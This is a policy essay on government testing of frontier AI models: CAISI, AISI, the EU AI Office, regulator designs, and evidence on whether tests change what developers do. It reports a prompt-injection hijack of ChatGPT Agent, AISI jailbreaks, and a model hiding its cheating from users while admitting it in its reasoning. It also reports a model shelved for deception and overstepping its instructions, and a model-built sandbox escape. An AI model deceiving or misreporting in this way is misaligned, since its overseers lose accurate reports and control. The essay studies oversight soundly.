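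The framework that the order required was ready by 3 August, two days after the deadline. A White House official confirmed this to reporters and said that companies would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders can't tell how long the government gets with each model or what a developer has to hand over. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on certain systems, according to ABC News.

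### What the centre has published since June

CAISI has continued to publish some of its work since the reported instruction, although ABC News wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's news listings include CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after that reported instruction. CAISI and AISI then published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST issued CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift on 24 November.

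Both assessments are of Chinese models, and the November draft is about methods. The Kimi K3 assessment includes American models mostly for comparison, and its text gives average results for the most capable ones without naming them.

This pattern fits an instruction that covered only American models, but two assessments are not much evidence. A centre that keeps losing directors might have published less anyway, and Britain's part in the Kimi K3 work may have made that work easier to publish.

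If the halt covers only American models, it affects the reports that are hardest to replace. Outsiders can download and test Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but only a few organisations can test an unreleased American model, and the public depends on them to learn what it can do.

### The September pledge and the October task force

On 29 September the administration obtained another voluntary promise, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that joined. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

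In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI, with the stated job of helping to maintain American leadership in the technology. Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and asked a council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. Neither Clayton's stated job nor the White House's description of the task force includes approving or rejecting individual models.

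The same month, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official told The Information, according to Reuters, that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI.

This is the argument for joining expertise and power, and it is reasonable. But moving staff closer to the decision doesn't give them legal authority to demand a model or delay its release. They also lose some of their distance from politicians, which was the main advantage of having no power. The reported plan would therefore have had many of the disadvantages of a merger without the main benefit.

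It is also harder to tell who is responsible than it was in January. The NSA director sets the cyber threshold, the Commerce Department formally owns the testing centre, two White House officials direct some of its work, and the head of the intelligence agencies coordinates them all. If a dangerous model were released, each could plausibly blame another.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

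In an October analysis by Mingyan Liu, the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The federation also criticises the lack of published criteria for trusted partners. A utility company that wants early access to a powerful model to find flaws in its own systems can't tell how to qualify.

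Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres. These centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are independent organisations that work almost entirely for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, which should limit the extra cost and delay. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

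The research centres would be a useful check on technical errors but a weaker one on the NSA's own interests, because they depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Those interests go beyond safety, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to an intelligence agency. In a memorandum three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An assessor from outside the defence budget, such as one from NIST or a university without defence contracts, would be better placed to object.

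There is a serious argument for keeping the tests secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to answer them or to fail them. Foreign spies would learn from a detailed result which model was worth stealing, and might also learn which weaknesses in American networks most worry the NSA. Companies are also more willing to lend an unreleased model to testers who won't discuss it.

This argument for secrecy applies mostly to the test questions and detailed results. The NSA could still publish how many models it had tested, how many counted as covered, and roughly which skills it had measured. It could release more once companies had fixed the relevant flaws. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. If a developer stays below a published threshold by making its model less capable of attacking networks, it has done what the government wanted. The danger is that a developer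 hides the ability instead, and better testing would address that more effectively than a secret threshold.

The NSA and NIST have faced this problem before, with encryption. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor adopted a cipher designed by IBM, the Data Encryption Standard, after the NSA had given secret advice on it. Critics suspected that unexplained parts of the design contained a hidden weakness. In the 1990s one of IBM's designers revealed that those parts protected the cipher against a kind of attack the NSA had wanted to keep secret. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that it could contain a back door, and in 2013, after leaked NSA documents had strengthened the suspicion that it did, NIST told people to stop using it. NIST's outside advisers concluded that the agency needed enough expertise of its own to be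 able to reject the NSA's advice.

The secret advice was probably sound in the first case but not in the second, and outsiders couldn't tell for years. NIST would be in a similar position under the order if it had to comment on a classified test without its own data.

Secrecy also doesn't guarantee security. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target for attackers. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms used tools that had leaked from the NSA.

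### A European regulator that can test

The EU AI Office combines the two jobs. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the office does most of the enforcement.

The office can first demand documents and information from a provider. It must explain why and set a deadline, and a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the documents don't settle the question, or if the office suspects a risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

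The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. It could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Even with these powers, the office doesn't approve models before release. A provider can launch first and deal with the office afterwards, much as a car manufacturer certifies its own cars and faces a recall if they don't meet the standards. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

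The best-known cases so far, the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of a German wiki, reached the office through OpenAI's own reports. A fine within the first few months is unlikely, because the office has to gather evidence, hear the company's answer and expect an appeal. The powers may still influence companies before anyone uses them, because a company can decline a request from AISI but risks a fine if it refuses a formal demand from Brussels.

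The drawback is that a developer answering the office has to assume that a frank answer could become evidence against it, so its lawyers will probably check every sentence. AISI's researchers are likely to have franker conversations with a company's engineers, but the company can end those conversations whenever it likes.

### Proposals for an American regulator

Congress could require federal tests before a model's release, according to the Congressional Research Service, which lists this as one of several options. Some bills would require tests for certain systems.

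The administration considered a different approach in July, an industry-funded body modelled on Finra. Finra is a private organisation that American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join. They pay its fees and follow its rules, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

Under another approach, accredited private auditors would test the models and a government agency would act on their reports. The FRONTIER Act would license such auditors, and Anthropic's June proposal also relies on outside evaluators.

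Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause, but the legislation he outlined would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

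| Proposal | Power | Who pays | Threat to independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory federal tests | The government could block a release | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Political pressure | Depends on hiring enough testers |
| Body modelled on Finra | Could discipline its members, with government review | Members' fees | A few large members provide most of the money | Could pay more and hire faster than an agency |
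| Accredited private auditors | A regulator acts on their reports | Developers, directly or through a common fund | Auditors want to keep their clients | Several can work at once |
| Amodei's November plan | The government could block training | Depends on the legislation | Evaluators may grow close to the laboratory they work in | A wait of perhaps 60–90 days between generations |

The main difficulty with a Finra for AI is that it would have so few members. Finra supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. The United States has only about five frontier developers. If they shared the costs equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget, and if two stopped cooperating, the body would lose 40% of the industry. A levy fixed by law would help with funding, but the body would still depend on the cooperation of a few companies.

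A private body might also be unable to block a model quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped Finra from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. By the same reasoning, an AI body might have to wait for a government agency to confirm an order against a developer, so it could be no faster than a regulator in an emergency.

How well private auditing works depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect auditors.

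An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on how to fix this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

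The Gujarat result supports part of Anthropic's June proposal, which includes random assignment and a common fund as options. But the researchers in Gujarat could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, and nobody can check a judgement about loss of control this way until testers agree on a method. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of competent auditors.

Amodei's idea of placing evaluators inside the laboratories has a precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant, where they can walk into the control room and read the records. It normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. An AI evaluator would probably need to move sooner, because frontier developers recruit from the same small group of experts as governments and can pay far more.

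The proposed wait would slow progress more than a review before release would, because developers use their newest models for research before they sell them. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, adding 60 days would make that eight months and slow progress by a quarter. Adding 90 days would make it nine months and slow progress by a third. The effect would be smaller if staff could do useful work without the new model during the wait.

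### Who would capture the regulator?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks repeated his August accusation of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's November plan. The accusation is partly plausible, because a regulator with few experts of its own would need help defining risky training, and Anthropic would be among the first to offer it.

The compulsory wait doesn't fit the accusation as well. It would apply when a developer had built a much stronger model, so it would delay the leading companies most often and give their rivals a few months to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose this rule, unless it expected the rule to apply to a competitor first. Congress can examine the wording of the law without deciding whether to trust Amodei, and that wording matters more than Anthropic's motives.

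Industry also has influence when regulation is weak. In May, technology executives and investors, reportedly including Sacks, spoke to the president in the hours before he postponed the first version of the order. A regulator bound by a statute would have to publish proposed rules and answer objections to them, so outsiders would have more evidence of who had influenced it.

The American experience of 2026 also suggests that a testing centre needs protection from government as well as industry. The reported halt on publication and the plan to move senior staff both came from the government. A fixed term for the centre's director would offer some protection, although American courts have recently given presidents more freedom to dismiss officials. A separate budget set by Congress might help more, because it would stop a department from quietly cutting the centre's funding.

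### Access without a veto

A body can have the power to demand access without the power to stop a release, though people who argue for joining the two jobs often treat these powers as inseparable. The NTSB has only the power to demand access. It can compel companies to hand over documents and witnesses to testify, and it publishes its findings. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer each safety recommendation and must give its reasons if it refuses. As in the dispute over the Washington collision, the FAA can still give an answer that the NTSB finds unacceptable, but the disagreement is public.

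The best arrangement for frontier models would probably follow that example. A testing centre would have a legal right to test the model without its safeguards, to see the developer's internal results and to have enough time for its work. A separate regulator would decide on release and would have to respond to the centre's findings in writing. Developers might be less open with such a centre than with one they worked with voluntarily, but that would matter less if the centre could examine the model and the results itself.

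The centre would also need a legal duty to publish its findings. A body that can't block a model can influence events only by telling people what it has found, so an official who stops it from publishing removes most of its influence. Congress could require a short public summary for every model tested, with the dangerous details in a classified annex.

The weak point of this design is that it can be too slow. A test in the last week before a launch might reveal a serious danger, and the regulator would need a few days to understand it. A 90-day deadline would not help. The law could instead let the centre trigger an automatic pause of perhaps ten days, which would end as soon as the regulator made a decision. A false alarm would then delay the launch by at most ten days.

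## Have government tests changed what developers do?

A legal right to test models would be of little use if nobody acted on the results. AISI and CAISI have tested frontier models for more than two years without power to enforce their findings. By now there should be some record of what their tests have changed.

A test can lead a developer to fix a flaw, strengthen a safeguard, or delay or limit a release. It can also lead a government to make a different decision. The test's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, if a government test finds a flaw that the company's own staff would have found a week later, the test has brought the fix forward by a week.

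### How often companies visibly respond

The broadest evidence is in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published policies. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk set in advance.

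The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific, proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

Companies may have acted on some of the 154, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or described the fix without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. If this happened in half of the 154, the real response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The 14% could also be too high, because a company may credit an outside tester with a fix it was already planning.

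The 86% figure also combines AISI and CAISI with universities and private testers, some of whom had no agreement with the developer, so it isn't a figure for governments alone. It depends on published reports, but government centres give their most sensitive findings about unreleased models to the developer in private. Developers have the best opportunity to act on those findings, which are probably the ones most often missing from the count.

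The Belfer Center researchers found documented evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one case involved binding action. The researchers want formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in medicines, transport and finance. Their figures support such arrangements mainly as a way to find out what companies do. The NTSB can count the FAA's unacceptable answers because the FAA has to answer, but a developer does not have to reply to AISI.

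### What OpenAI changed after government tests

Some of the best-documented fixes are in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. This worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites.

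OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had received early access to the product but attacked the released version, so customers were probably exposed for a short time. OpenAI's account does not mention a second test by CAISI.

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse lasted longer. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let harmful material through without a check, changed how it enforced its rules, and gave some of its filters further training.

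AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on many different requests. They also set off so many alarms while developing one that an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

Unlike criminals, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. Some of the weaknesses they found would have been hard for anyone else to find, so the number fixed may overstate how much harm was prevented. This is still the strongest documented case, because the same testers attacked the safeguards before and after the changes.

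AISI's experts took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but according to Digital Watch, a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

All three cases involve OpenAI. The main source for the first two is the company's own announcement, which it wrote to show the value of the partnerships.

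### Models that OpenAI held back after its own tests

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI based this on internal tests. The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

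Further tests confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections, including encrypting saved versions of the model and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. An accident and the company's own tests had prompted the changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) traces the first of the stricter controls to the Hugging Face break-in.

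OpenAI went further with the next version. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), but OpenAI dropped it because of what it had found in internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

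### Has a government test had the same result?

No public record appears to show that a developer cancelled or postponed a model because of a finding by AISI or CAISI. In the nearest case, the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

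Officials had been able to preview the model, and a source told Axios that they stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability. The source did not name a test, a score or a flaw. The commerce secretary also wanted to make sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, which suggests that some of the testing was unfinished. AISI had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, which completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts. American officials could have relied on that result, but there is no public evidence that they did.

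OpenAI also had a reason to agree regardless of the test results. The request came two weeks after the government sent Anthropic the export control directive that took its best models offline, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea but objected to the government "picking the customers", teiss reported.

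AISI had found some deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. When its testers gave the model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, the model often played down or left out its cheating in its summaries for the user, while describing it as cheating in its reasoning. OpenAI included this in the model's system card and judged its safeguards sufficient for general availability. Three months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over deception that its own staff had found. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI takes its own tests more seriously than AISI's, because GPT-6.1 may have deceived people far more often than GPT-5.6.

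A simpler reason to expect internal tests to have more effect is that a developer's own policy can require it to act on the results. OpenAI's safety policy required it to add safeguards once it suspected that Astra was at the Critical level. No comparable rule requires a developer to act on a bad result from AISI, and that result may arrive only days before the launch.

Government tests may have influenced ministers more than developers. Britain's prime minister set up a cabinet committee on AI in November after briefings from AISI. But that summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, might have led to the committee even without the briefings.

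### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Much of the evidence is confidential. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier AI companies largely control what outsiders assess, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. OpenAI's public description of GPT-5.6's safeguards, for example, summarises an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. According to Gizmodo, US officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

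Because testing periods are short, public records are likely to contain more quick repairs than deeper changes. A developer can adjust a filter within a week but usually can't retrain a model. If a tester finds a problem in the model's underlying behaviour, the developer may correct it only in the next model, months later, and may not mention the test.

Companies and their contractors test the same models at the same time as governments do. While AISI was attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI was running three other testing campaigns that took more than 5,000 hours. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to break ChatGPT Agent's protections, and 16 of the attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds. The GPT-5.6 system card includes results from the outside testers METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio.

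OpenAI's own automated attacks on GPT-5.6 also found a universal jailbreak that let an attacker solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI made changes, an attacker using that jailbreak could solve none of them. If AISI had reported the same jailbreak that week, outsiders could not have told which discovery led to the fix.

Researchers also lack a suitable comparison group. The leading American developers all have agreements with the US centre, and the models that governments don't test before release tend to come from smaller or foreign companies, so any difference in safety might be due to money or staff. Comparing models over time doesn't isolate the effect of testing either. GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques. It is also hard to credit NIST's face recognition tests with improvements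 in that software, since developers would have improved it anyway.

Some of the benefit may come before a test begins, because a company that expects AISI to attack its safeguards might look harder for weaknesses. AISI would then find less to report, and its programme would appear to have achieved little.

### Records that would make the effect measurable

Developers and testing centres could collect most of the missing evidence cheaply, and could keep the dangerous details confidential.

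| Record | Who would keep it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release date, fixed before testing starts | The centre | Whether the release was later delayed |
| Date on which each team found each flaw | The developer and the centre, separately | Whether the company already knew about it |
| Identifying code (hash) of the model, and the settings of its safeguards, before and after | The developer | Whether the product changed |
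| Results of repeating the old attack and trying new ones | The centre | Whether the fix worked |
| Written reply to each serious finding | The developer or regulator | What decision followed, and why |

The separate lists of flaws would be especially useful. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws, a government centre finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The centre has found 4 that the company missed. The lists also give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither team found. The centre found 8 of the company's 20, or 40%. If its 12 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. The two teams have found 24 between them, so about 6 remain.

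Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two teams find flaws independently, but both will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number remaining would probably be higher than 6. The teams would also have to finalise their lists before sharing them.

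Someone would need to check that the company reported its dates honestly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. Evaluators with this access could see when the company first discussed a flaw and whether a government finding changed its plans.

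Even complete records would not show what the company would have done without the test. An experiment that assigned tests at random, as one in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, could give a better estimate. Suppose a developer's safeguards cover 20 kinds of dangerous request. AISI could choose 10 at random to test before launch, and a separate team could attack all 20 afterwards. If the safeguards for the 10 that AISI tested took longer to break on average, its testing would be the likely reason.

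AISI would have less freedom to concentrate on the most worrying safeguards, although it could always test the worst few and choose at random among the rest. Repairing one safeguard might also strengthen others, which would make the measured effect too small. With only 10 safeguards in each group, chance could easily hide a modest improvement, so AISI would need to repeat the experiment on many models.
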